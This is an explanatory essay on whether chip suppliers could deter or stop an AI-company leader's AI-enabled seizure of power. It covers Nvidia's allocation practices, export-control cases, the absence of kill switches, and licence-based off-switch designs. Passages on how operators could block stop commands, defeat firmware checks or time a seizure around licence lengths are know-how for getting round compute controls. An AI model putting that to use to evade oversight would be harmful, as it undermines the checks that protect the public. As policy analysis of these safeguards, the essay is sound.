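# Why chip suppliers can withhold future capacity but not installed hardware

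## AI companies' dependence on chips and the argument that it deters a seizure of power

Companies that build the most capable AI systems depend on specialised chips. A handful of firms design those chips, and a single firm in Taiwan makes nearly all of the advanced ones. Demand exceeds what the industry can make, so an AI company that hopes to keep pace needs its suppliers' goodwill as well as its investors' money. In debates about AI risk, people sometimes cite this dependence as a reassurance. They argue that a company leader who tried to use AI to seize political power would lose access to chips, and that a leader who foresaw this would not try. The strength of that argument depends on what a company that already has a great many chips running would lose if suppliers refused to sell it more.

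### What the chips do

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which developed from chips for drawing computer graphics. Google designs its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and Amazon has a series called Trainium. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 when it was released in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware. One accelerator at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven.

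Developers produce a model by training it. They feed in data, typically a vast quantity of text, and software repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to make its predictions slightly better. This work has to be split among many chips. *How AI Chips Are Made*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives an estimated 10,000 chips for OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and a reported 25,000 newer ones for GPT-4 in 2023. If a run on 25,000 chips lasts three months, a single chip would need more than 6,000 years to do the same work. Epoch AI, which IAPS cites, estimates that about 40% of the growth in training computation came from using more chips, and the rest from better chips and longer runs.

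Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but each answer needs its own computation, and a service with hundreds of millions of users must supply it all day. Agents, which are AI systems that work through long tasks on their own, add to the demand because one request can set off hours of computation. For anyone worried about concentrated power, inference matters at least as much as training, because the number of copies of a model that a company can run at once depends on how many chips it has.

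Because AI chips differ widely in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because it relies on paper specifications, and memory and the links between chips also affect how much useful work a fleet does. The choice of measure can greatly affect growth estimates. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put one year's growth in capacity for running agents at 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

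### From design to data centre

Nvidia is the largest designer of AI accelerators, and its chips made up over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity in use in late 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer. The designer then sends files describing the chip's physical layout to a foundry, a company that fabricates chips to other firms' designs. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all leading accelerators, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch firm that is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest features.

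A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside it and is fast enough to keep up with it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of this memory. It is the most expensive component of an accelerator, and Epoch AI considers it perhaps the tightest limit on production as of late 2025. The memory goes to a packager, usually TSMC again, which joins it to the processor in one unit.

Server builders then mount the finished accelerators in servers and racks, which go to a host, the company that owns or operates the data centre. The host provides the building, cooling and electricity. Many hosts are cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The chain ends with the lab that trains and runs the models. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing from hosts. A supplier is a company that designs, makes or sells accelerators or their essential parts. Google and Amazon are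 both suppliers and hosts.

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used public documents to chart links among some 4,500 organisations in the industry. They call one organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. They argue that such dependencies create power, most of all at chokepoints where a few firms control an input. Scarcity adds to that power because, when customers want more chips than exist, a supplier must decide who gets chips, how many and when, which is called allocation. Fortune (2026) reported that the chip shortage had reached even Nvidia's own research teams.

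Nvidia's judgements about what is practical influence the designs that frontier labs can explore, but *Pathways to AGI* (2026) is wrong to describe the company as a sole supplier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had around 500,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's Trainium2 chips on a single campus in Indiana at the end of 2025. Anthropic also rents Google's TPUs. The closest thing to a single point of control is the foundry that makes most of the rival designs.

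### The deterrence argument

An AI-enabled seizure of power by the head of an AI company, perhaps with a few associates, would be an illegitimate takeover of a state, with AI systems doing work that once required many willing people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) treats it as one form of a wider danger that also includes seizures by heads of state and military officials. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a coup today needs the cooperation of many people, whose reluctance limits what a would-be ruler can attempt. She expects capable AI to remove that limit because a leader could add workers by running more copies of a model, although she grants that a shortage of computing power might slow this down.

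That shortage is where the deterrence argument starts. If soldiers and officials no longer have to cooperate, chip suppliers still do, and their refusal might do the job that mass refusal used to do. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The leader needs future chips, because those the company already has would not be enough.
2. Suppliers would refuse to provide them.
3. The loss would arrive soon enough to matter, while the outcome was still open.
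4. The leader could not get round the refusal by obtaining comparable computing elsewhere.

A cut-off defeats a seizure only if all four conditions are true. Deterrence requires less, because it depends on what the leader expects beforehand. A leader who thinks a cut-off is likely but not certain, and would be ruinous, may never attempt a seizure.

The evidence that labs need future chips is strong. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If its supply had stopped at the end of 2024, it would have finished 2025 with less than a quarter of the computing power it actually had. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, while its data centre capacity grew from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its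 data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026). The company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, argued that more computing power would have brought in customers and revenue even faster, according to Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending*. Leading AI companies whose accounts allow a breakdown spend 54% to 62% of their money on chips and the computing time to run them. Forethought lists buying more chips among the ways a frontrunner might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

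However, these figures describe companies competing for customers. Much of the growth went to serving paying users, and a leader bent on seizing power might care much less about those users. The argument requires that such a leader need chips to take and hold power, and commercial growth is only indirect evidence of that.

Suppliers would have good reasons to refuse to sell chips to an AI company that was trying to seize power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that preventing such a concentration is in almost everyone's interest, including that of most people who are powerful now, because they stand to lose out to whoever wins. Chip executives belong in that group, although the article's list of reasons why power might stay distributed does not mention chip suppliers. A supplier that refused would also lose little revenue, because chips are so scarce that another buyer would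 take whatever it withheld. Few firms would have to agree, since a refusal by TSMC alone would cut off most alternative sources of new chips.

The deterrence argument has two weaknesses. First, suppliers can refuse to provide chips only once they know what is happening, and 80,000 Hours expects people seeking power to hide their activities, perhaps while AI is advancing too fast for outsiders to follow. Second, suppliers may prefer to side with the winners because they could share in the gains. Hadshar's sketch of how power might concentrate includes chip supply-chain companies among the actors that pull ahead, along with AI companies and their host governments.

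One point in the argument's favor is that new chips go into use quickly. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that hardware took about three months from delivery to earning money, and by late 2025 this had fallen to a matter of weeks. A cancelled delivery would therefore leave an AI company short of expected capacity fairly soon. The effect would be delayed somewhat because the supplier can't withhold chips it has already shipped, even if they are not yet running. If the lag is one quarter, as Epoch AI assumes, about 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were not yet running at that point.

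A company that was refused chips would probably struggle to find new ones elsewhere. If it turned from Nvidia to another designer, it would usually still depend on TSMC and the same three memory makers. Designing its own chip would take a year or more, and the company would then need the same foundry. It could, however, rent chips that are already installed. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre of roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents belonging to its competitor xAI, and no supplier had to ship anything to Anthropic. It is less clear that a host would make such a deal with someone in the middle of a seizure of power, particularly if the host hoped to receive its own next order of chips.

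The argument is serious. It does not require suppliers to act heroically, and losing access to more computing is a grave commercial threat to a lab that has been quadrupling its computing every year. Its weak point is that "cut off" can mean either withholding future capacity or taking away hardware already installed.

### Stock and flow

A flow is an amount per period, such as the number of accelerators delivered to a company in a quarter. A stock is an amount at a given moment, such as the company's installed fleet, the accelerators it has in place and can use now. Suppliers control the flow, but they have already handed over the accelerators in the installed fleet.

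Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators running and another 100,000 on order. Its supplier learns that the company's leader is trying to seize power and cancels the order. The company will have half the chips it planned on, but no fewer than it had before the cancellation. Suppliers currently have no way to recall or switch off chips that are already running, so the company can keep training and running models on the 100,000 it has.

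Colossus 1 fits these numbers closely. According to Epoch AI, it held about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, which made it the largest AI data centre in the world, and about 200,000 by February 2025. By June 2025 the largest site, which Amazon had built for Anthropic, held 300,000. If chip deliveries to Colossus had stopped in September 2024, it would have kept all its computing power but fallen from first place to a third of the leader's size in under ten months, because others kept building.

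Accelerators are durable machines, unlike electricity, which a data centre uses as it arrives. When the power supply fails and the backup runs out, every chip stops. Talk of cutting off a company's chips is persuasive partly because it brings such cases to mind. The supply-chain map by Cen and colleagues is useful for finding chokepoints, but it mainly shows relationships between organisations. Ending a supply relationship stops further deliveries but does not remove chips that have already arrived.

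New chip deliveries still matter. If the company in the example planned to quadruple its fleet within a year, as OpenAI did, it would have 100,000 chips installed and 300,000 on order, and a refusal would mean losing three quarters of the fleet it was counting on. That would badly hurt a leader whose plans took years while rivals kept buying, but it might hardly affect one who could finish in a few months using chips already installed. The premise about need therefore has to be that the installed fleet is too small for the seizure itself, and the premise about timing has to be that the fleet would wear out or fall too far behind before the leader's position was secure.

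## How suppliers can cut off future capacity

A refusal to sell affects an AI company only when hardware it was counting on fails to arrive. How soon that happens depends on which step between an order and a running server the supplier stops. If the supplier only declines new orders, the customer's computing capacity might keep growing for most of a year, because the chips already promised keep arriving. If the supplier stops shipments, that growth probably ends within weeks or a few months.

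### From order to working server

Customers first give the supplier a forecast and a purchase order. According to a summary on SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry forum, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that Nvidia reviews these, checks whether customers' data centres are ready, and allocates chips in the order the purchase orders came in. A customer whose data centre is unfinished may drop down the list.

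Nvidia books factory space before it receives these orders. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Jensen Huang*, that the company now works on bottlenecks years in advance. A standard accelerator still in production at the foundry isn't assigned to a particular buyer, so if Nvidia turns a customer away at this stage, it can send the chip to the next customer in line.

Waiting times for Nvidia systems vary widely. *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) gives examples from firms that install them. A director at one large firm said business customers could wait 8 to 12 months for their hardware. Another installer was hearing 12 to 16 weeks from Dell and MSI, while Supermicro, which had taken the risk of building up stock, could ship certain models in about 2 weeks.

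Those are ordinary business customers, and a cloud company that buys hundreds of thousands of chips will have its own delivery schedule. Still, the figures suggest how slowly the mildest kind of refusal works. If a supplier with a year-long backlog turns down new orders but honours the old ones, the customer's fleet keeps growing for that year. To have an effect sooner, the supplier has to go back on orders it has already accepted.

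A supplier can act alone only until the servers leave the factory. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia had the firms that build its AI servers halt deliveries to four South-East Asian countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, until it had decided how to follow new US export controls.

After delivery, the host mounts the servers and connects power, cooling and network cables. CoreWeave can do this within weeks. It takes longer if the site isn't ready, and Huang told Patel, perhaps half-jokingly, that the hardest bottleneck was plumbers and electricians. A supplier can refuse to provide engineering help. Nvidia, for example, helped xAI operate its systems and could decline to do the same for another customer. That might slow installation, but the customer would already have the hardware.

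Chips that have been delivered but are not yet running fall between future capacity and installed hardware. Faisal, citing a report by the technology news site The Information, writes that Nvidia can reclaim chips if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule. Nvidia has not published the terms. It could easily enforce a right to redirect chips that are still in its own supply chain. To take back delivered chips, it would need the customer to let it collect them, or a court and the police to force the customer to do so. A customer in the middle of seizing a state might not comply.

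This backlog can be large. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2025, an average of 108,000 a month. If shipments to a company growing at that pace stopped overnight, and hardware took a quarter to go from shipment to service, the company would still bring about 325,000 more H100-equivalents online. With a four-week lag, it would bring about 100,000 online. The company would fall behind its plan only after that, when its fleet would stop growing.

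### How Nvidia decides who gets chips

Nvidia says it does not ration chips by price. In *CEO Jensen Huang Says NVIDIA ‘Never’ Sells Chips to the Highest Bidder*, South (2026) reports Huang's account that Nvidia keeps to the prices it has quoted and that the queue gets longer when demand surges. This matters for a cut-off because someone has to decide who may join a queue, whereas an auction would sell to anyone with enough money, and frontier labs can raise a lot of it.

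A queue also constrains the seller somewhat. Nvidia's customers watch each other closely, and Fortune (2024) explained why Huang needed them to believe that he had no favourites. Customers who suspected otherwise might order more than they needed, to be safe, or turn to AMD. An arbitrary refusal would therefore make buyers outside the dispute trust Nvidia less. They would be very unlikely to object if Nvidia refused to supply a man who was overthrowing a government, but they might well object if it acted on a suspicion it could not prove.

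Chip allocation seems to involve more personal judgement than a first-come, first-served rule suggests. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports that Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has always kept a close eye on which cloud customers get what. He resigned briefly in the autumn of 2026, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November after input from "senior levels" of the US government, according to The New Indian Express' *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO after US government input* (2026). So the decision to refuse a customer may rest with very few people, and the US government takes an interest in who those people are.

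The bigger practical difficulty is that Nvidia often doesn't sell directly to the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent chips from hosts, which also serve other customers. To cut off a lab, Nvidia would have to withhold chips from every host that serves the lab or get those hosts to deny the lab access to new chips.

Nvidia has recently gained more ways to cut off future capacity at neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. Faisal reports that Nvidia now requires them to list their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* covers a stronger claim, that Nvidia told cloud providers they could lease its GPUs only to customers it had approved. Many neoclouds also depend on Nvidia for financial backing, and The Information's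 *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares the company to a central bank for them. This backing gives Nvidia a second source of leverage, but also a reason to hesitate, since a neocloud that loses its largest customer may not be able to pay its debts.

The largest cloud companies are much harder to pressure. They accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to late October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Nvidia could in principle threaten to withhold chips from Microsoft unless Microsoft kept them from a particular lab. But it would be threatening one of its best customers, and the threat would probably work only if Microsoft already agreed with Nvidia.

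### Shortage and signs of a glut

Allocation gives suppliers power only while chips are scarce. Huang said scarcity helps Nvidia because buyers who can get only a limited amount will choose the best, as PC Gamer reported in *'I think the fact that everything is scarce is fantastic for us'*.

Nvidia expects the shortage to last through 2027. In August 2026 its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that customers' forecasts implied sales would double the next year, but that the company expected them to grow only about 70% because its suppliers could not keep up. Martin cites analysts' average estimate of $411 billion for Nvidia's revenue in the current fiscal year. Doubling that gives $822 billion, and 70% growth gives about $699 billion, which would leave about $123 billion of demand unmet. Martin more cautiously puts the gap at roughly $100 billion. The main constraint is memory, which Kress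 expected to become even more expensive.

Nvidia has been buying up future production. In April 2026 Patel put its purchase commitments to foundries, memory makers and packagers at almost $100 billion. By late October its supply commitments had reached $390 billion, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, according to secwatch.observer. Other reports give larger figures. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* draws on the research firm SemiAnalysis. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. The $530 billion therefore probably covers more than the $390 billion does, and much of the difference is likely to be money Nvidia has promised to its customers.

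Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter and a gross margin of about 75%, so the goods it sold cost it around $29 billion. At that rate, even the smaller number, $390 billion, would pay for more than three years of production, or about two years if sales grow by 70% a year.

Nvidia loses little by refusing a customer while other buyers are waiting. In a weaker market, refusal would be expensive because Nvidia would still have to pay its suppliers under these commitments, especially if the customer wanted hundreds of thousands of chips.

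By late November there were some signs that demand was weakening. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that thousands of B300s, a recent Nvidia accelerator, had come up for resale and that B300 rents had fallen by about 7% in a month.

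This is limited evidence. Many of those B300s were on their way to data centres that serve Chinese companies, and they need new buyers because a US rule closed off that business on 19 November. The quantities are also small for a frontier lab. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per B300, 10,000 B300s come to 25,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the compute OpenAI added in a week in 2025.

Faisal reports that the investment bank Jefferies thinks the new rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. But if $123 billion of demand is going unmet, other customers should buy whatever the Chinese renters no longer can, and Nvidia should lose almost no revenue. Either the analysts counted the orders at risk without allowing for replacement buyers, or they think the shortage is smaller than Nvidia says. It may be, because Kress's figure is based on customers' own forecasts,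 and customers who fear being left short have good reason to ask for more than they need, as Fortune described in 2024.

The shortage still looks real at the end of 2026, mostly because of memory. However, a supplier's leverage could shrink substantially within a year, even if no one tries to reduce it. The deterrence argument is usually based on the assumption that scarcity is permanent, but it may be limited to these few years.

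### Other designers and the factories they share

A refusal by Nvidia alone would hurt some labs much more than others. According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own TPUs. The computing power available to its AI researchers could probably keep growing without Nvidia. Patel describes Anthropic as relying mainly on TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, so it too would be fairly well protected. OpenAI relies on Nvidia's GPUs and would suffer more, although its own programming tools can prepare code for other makers' chips.

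Huang disputes that these chips are real substitutes. He told Patel that Nvidia's systems run every kind of program and that anyone can operate them, whereas a company that builds its own chips generally has to run them itself. He also argued that AI advances through new algorithms, which are easier to invent on a flexible chip. Patel replied that AI consists largely of the same predictable matrix multiplications, and that the biggest customers write their own low-level code anyway. He pointed out that Claude and Gemini, arguably two of the three best models at the time, had been trained on TPUs. Patel's argument is stronger for frontier labs. Huang's applies more to smaller customers, and perhaps to a lab that has only used GPUs and would need time to rewrite its software.

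The other alternatives are more limited. AMD sells accelerators to anyone, and Microsoft and Meta have their own chips, but Epoch AI notes that Microsoft and Meta produce far fewer than Google and Amazon. In practice, a lab that lost Nvidia as a supplier would turn to Google or Amazon. Both compete with the labs they supply, and both would have the same reasons as Nvidia to refuse someone who was seizing power.

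Even if a substitute supplier agreed to provide chips, it would still have to get them made, and the substitutes compete for the same manufacturing capacity. Patel quotes SemiAnalysis as expecting AI to use 60% of the output of TSMC's N3 manufacturing process in 2026 and 86% in 2027. When AI was a small part of a factory's business, a chip designer could expand by taking capacity from phone and laptop makers, but at 86% there would be little left to take. Making more TPUs would then mean making fewer AI chips designed by another company, unless TSMC built new factories.

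Huang thinks no bottleneck of this kind lasts longer than two or three years. He meant this as reassurance about the industry's growth, but two or three years is a long wait for a company that has just lost its main supplier.

Nvidia is reserving production capacity for commercial reasons, but a side effect is that a customer it refuses has fewer other places to buy chips. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, describes billion-dollar deals with six major suppliers that cover packaging, chip testing, optical parts and substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of the machine. The extra supply arrives in 2027 and 2028. Nvidia has since announced further substrate agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics. Tom's Hardware argues that this buying effectively denies rivals enough capacity at TSMC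 and elsewhere.

This shifts leverage upstream to TSMC and the three memory makers, but they would find it hard to target a single AI lab. TSMC does not sell to OpenAI or Anthropic. It sells to Nvidia, Google and Amazon, whose chips go to many users, so if it stopped making TPUs to cut off one lab, it would also cut off Google. More plausibly, TSMC could tell its customers that it will keep making their chips only if none of those chips reach a certain company. The chip designers would have to cooperate and get the companies that host their chips to comply.

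A halt by TSMC would be nearly impossible to get round, but it would also be the slowest to take effect. When a foundry stops work on a design, the chips that have already left it still go through packaging and assembly, and the lab receives them all. A halt to server shipments would take effect within weeks, though other designers' chips would stay on the market. TSMC is therefore the greatest threat to a leader who expects to need years, while refusals by the companies closest to the data centre matter most if everything might be over in months.

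### Nvidia's limits on Chinese customers

A chip supplier can restrict whom its buyers rent chips to. The US has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres abroad. On 3 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, adds that Nvidia gave the instruction orally through its sales staff and had never imposed such a limit before. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report.

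The US government followed within two weeks. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, data centres abroad need a licence to supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Companies that sell Nvidia's chips then went further than Nvidia or the government. They told neoclouds that they would supply no GPUs if any of the resulting capacity went to Chinese firms, CNBC reported on 26 November. For buyers who dealt with those sellers, the permitted share had fallen from just under half to zero in 23 days.

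So suppliers can act quickly and with little formality, and they will give up some sales to do it. The 51% rule came before the US government's own rule, but the government had been pressing the issue for years and Nvidia may have anticipated its rule.

However, Nvidia, the sellers and the government all left existing arrangements alone. Nvidia's limit applied to new contracts, and the sellers' condition applied to chips they had not yet supplied. Even the government gave data centres already over its threshold until 17 February 2027, according to Faisal. A Chinese company with a rental contract in October could, for the most part, still use its chips in November, but it had lost the prospect of getting more through these suppliers. Some other routes remained open. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported black-market prices of $2.8 million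 for a rack of B300s, so chips were still available but scarce and expensive.

The case is also easier than the one the deterrence argument needs. A neocloud can usually tell whether a tenant has its headquarters in China, and the government had spent four years explaining why that mattered. In the deterrence case, Nvidia would have to single out an American company whose executives were planning to seize power, with no public list to identify them. That company might be its cloud provider's biggest tenant, and Nvidia would have to act early enough for the lost deliveries to make a difference.

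Customer lists give Nvidia one option that it did not use against Chinese renters. It could make a neocloud's next batch of chips conditional on what the neocloud does with the machines it already has. The threat would still concern future chips, but a neocloud that badly wanted them might evict a tenant from its existing machines. Whether it would or could do so depends on who controls the building.

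## Why installed chips cannot be switched off from afar, and designs that would allow it

A supplier that could stop a chip by remote command would not need a host's help. Nvidia says no such command exists for its GPUs. Researchers have proposed accelerators that would stop unless they kept receiving permission to run, but the accelerators AI companies use today do not work that way.

### Nvidia's denial

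In August 2025, Nvidia wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have" kill switches or backdoors. A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor would let someone access it without the owner's knowledge.

The Chinese and US governments had both given Nvidia reason to speak. On 31 July China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker accelerator made for the Chinese market. In May members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters verify where their chips end up, and some commentators wanted remote off-switches as well. The American proposals made the Chinese suspicion more plausible, because a buyer who knew that US politicians wanted controls in exported chips might well wonder whether some were already there.

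Nvidia argues that kill switches are a security risk because anyone who finds one can use it, including hackers and hostile states, and GPUs run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. Engineers normally layer protections so that no single failure brings a system down, and a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while leaving the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and government access also made people distrust it. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

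The Clipper Chip also failed in a way that Nvidia does not mention. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the government's access and still use the chip's encryption. People who hold AI chips might similarly be able to defeat a built-in off-switch and keep using the chips.

Later events are consistent with Nvidia's denial, although the company had a commercial motive for it and outsiders cannot easily check every circuit in a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Chinese customers would be unlikely to buy chips that they thought Washington could turn off. *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings* (Yildirim, 2026) describes reports that at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips had gone to China, including some under US export restrictions. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), an analysis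 for the Council on Foreign Relations, says that senators repeatedly asked Huang how many had gone to one Singaporean company and that he gave no number. If Nvidia could have found and disabled such chips, it would have had strong reasons to do so before the hearings.

This is weak evidence, because a company with a secret switch might save it for something more serious than smuggling. A secret switch might stop a seizure of power, but it would do little to deter one, because a leader who believed Nvidia's denial would not expect it.

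### Seeing, locating and stopping a chip

People debating chip tracking often confuse seeing a chip's status, locating it and stopping it. Seeing its status means receiving telemetry, which is the server's reports on things such as load, temperature and errors. Locating it means working out which country or building it is in. Stopping it means making it cease computing with or without its holder's consent, and a supplier must be able to do this to cut off chips that are already installed.

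Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software reports chips' status and location. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor chips across several data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* notes that the software was largely optional until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia said it would require it of all neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia describes it as a tool for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for US Commerce Department audits, and the description mentions no way to disable the products.

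The software judges location partly from communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a trusted server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in China. A slow answer does not prove that the chip is far away, because a busy network also causes delay.

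Location verification is useful against smugglers. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats it as a way to help regulators enforce export controls. It adds almost nothing against the head of an American AI company, because the company's largest data centres are too big to hide.

Fleet Intelligence also covers few chips so far. Nvidia puts the number at over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Even if 100,000 GPUs were all B300s, worth about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, they would equal 250,000 H100-equivalents, little more than 1% of the 20 million that suppliers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The new requirement will raise the number, but it leaves out American neoclouds and the large American cloud companies that host most of the frontier labs' chips.

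The software could still alert Nvidia to a problem. If a neocloud's GPUs stopped reporting, Nvidia could hold back the next delivery. That would again threaten only future capacity, and the GPUs already installed would keep working.

### Why a stop command is unreliable

If Nvidia added a stop command to its next accelerator, the command would have to pass through the data centre's network and the server to reach the chip. Whoever runs that equipment could block the command, even at a site that needs an internet connection to serve customers.

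Petrie (2025) argues in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to stolen or smuggled chips that are offline, physically shielded and in unknown places. An AI company's chips are in known places, but that does not help if the person the supplier wants to stop controls the network.

A chip that relies on a stop command keeps running if the command never arrives, whereas Petrie's proposal would make the chip stop whenever outside messages stop arriving. This design is called a dead man's switch, after the handle a train driver must hold down to keep the train running. An operator who blocked all outside messages would therefore shut down the company's own chips.

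Requiring accelerators to get regular permission to run would remove much of the difference between future capacity and installed hardware. The owner would still have the chips but could use them only while the supplier, or whoever gives the permission, kept renewing it. The owner would depend on that party roughly as it depends on the power company.

### How a licence-based off-switch works

In a licence-based off-switch, the licence is a short message with a digital signature. The issuing authority signs each licence with a private key, which is a secret number. The chip contains the matching public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to produce them. Nobody can learn how to forge licences by taking a chip apart, because the private key is not in it.

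Petrie's version works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero. It generates a random number that it will use only once, called a nonce.
2. The owner's computers pass this number to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number and sends it back.
4. The chip checks the signature and confirms that the licence matches its number.
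5. If both checks succeed, the chip adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation that the licence controls uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

The one-time number prevents an owner from reusing a saved licence. Petrie suggests 128 random bits, which allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different numbers. He puts the chance that a new number matches any earlier licence at around 1 in 10²⁵, but the figures he lists (a million chips with a thousand checking circuits each, two licences per circuit per day, for five years) give about 1 in 10²⁶.

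The allowance counts operations, so an idle chip uses little of it. But a chip that loses power loses its whole allowance and needs a new licence when it restarts. A brief power failure during a dispute with the authority could therefore stop a fleet that would otherwise have run for days.

The more use each licence allows, the longer chips can keep running after the authority refuses to sign another. Small allowances would stop chips quickly, but an ordinary network fault could then cut off innocent customers. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which leaves time to restore the connection or, in an emergency, to carry licences to the site on a storage device. With seven-day licences and chips in constant use, a fleet would run for three and a half days on average after the authority stopped signing, and for seven at most. With three-month licences, the average would be about six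 weeks, and a leader who chose the right moment would have the full three months. The authority would also have to avoid signing licences far in advance, because their allowances add up.

A weekly licence would be a much stronger threat than a halt to shipments, which leaves installed chips running. But both depend on knowing about a planned seizure, and an authority that does not know will keep signing licences.

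### Firmware, security blocks and sealed enclosures

The quickest way to add a licence check is to put it in firmware, the maker-signed low-level software that a chip needs to start and run. Petrie proposed this in earlier work, using security hardware that chips already have. A maker would not need to redesign the chip, so it could perhaps add the check to models already in production.

Firmware has two drawbacks. First, a single mechanism would guard the whole chip, and Petrie thinks a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it. Second, a maker could write licensed firmware for chips already running, but operators would have to install it, and few would volunteer. A supplier could make installation a condition of the next delivery, much as Nvidia has done with Fleet Intelligence, but its leverage would again depend on the customer wanting new chips.

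Petrie's 2025 design builds thousands of copies of the check into the chip's own circuits. Each "security block" generates its own one-time numbers, checks its own licences and controls a small but essential part of the chip, such as some of the circuitry for addition or a junction that routes data. If enough blocks stop, the chip's calculations go wrong. In computer security an attacker usually has to succeed only once, but here an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working parts beside them, and then do the same to every other chip in the fleet.

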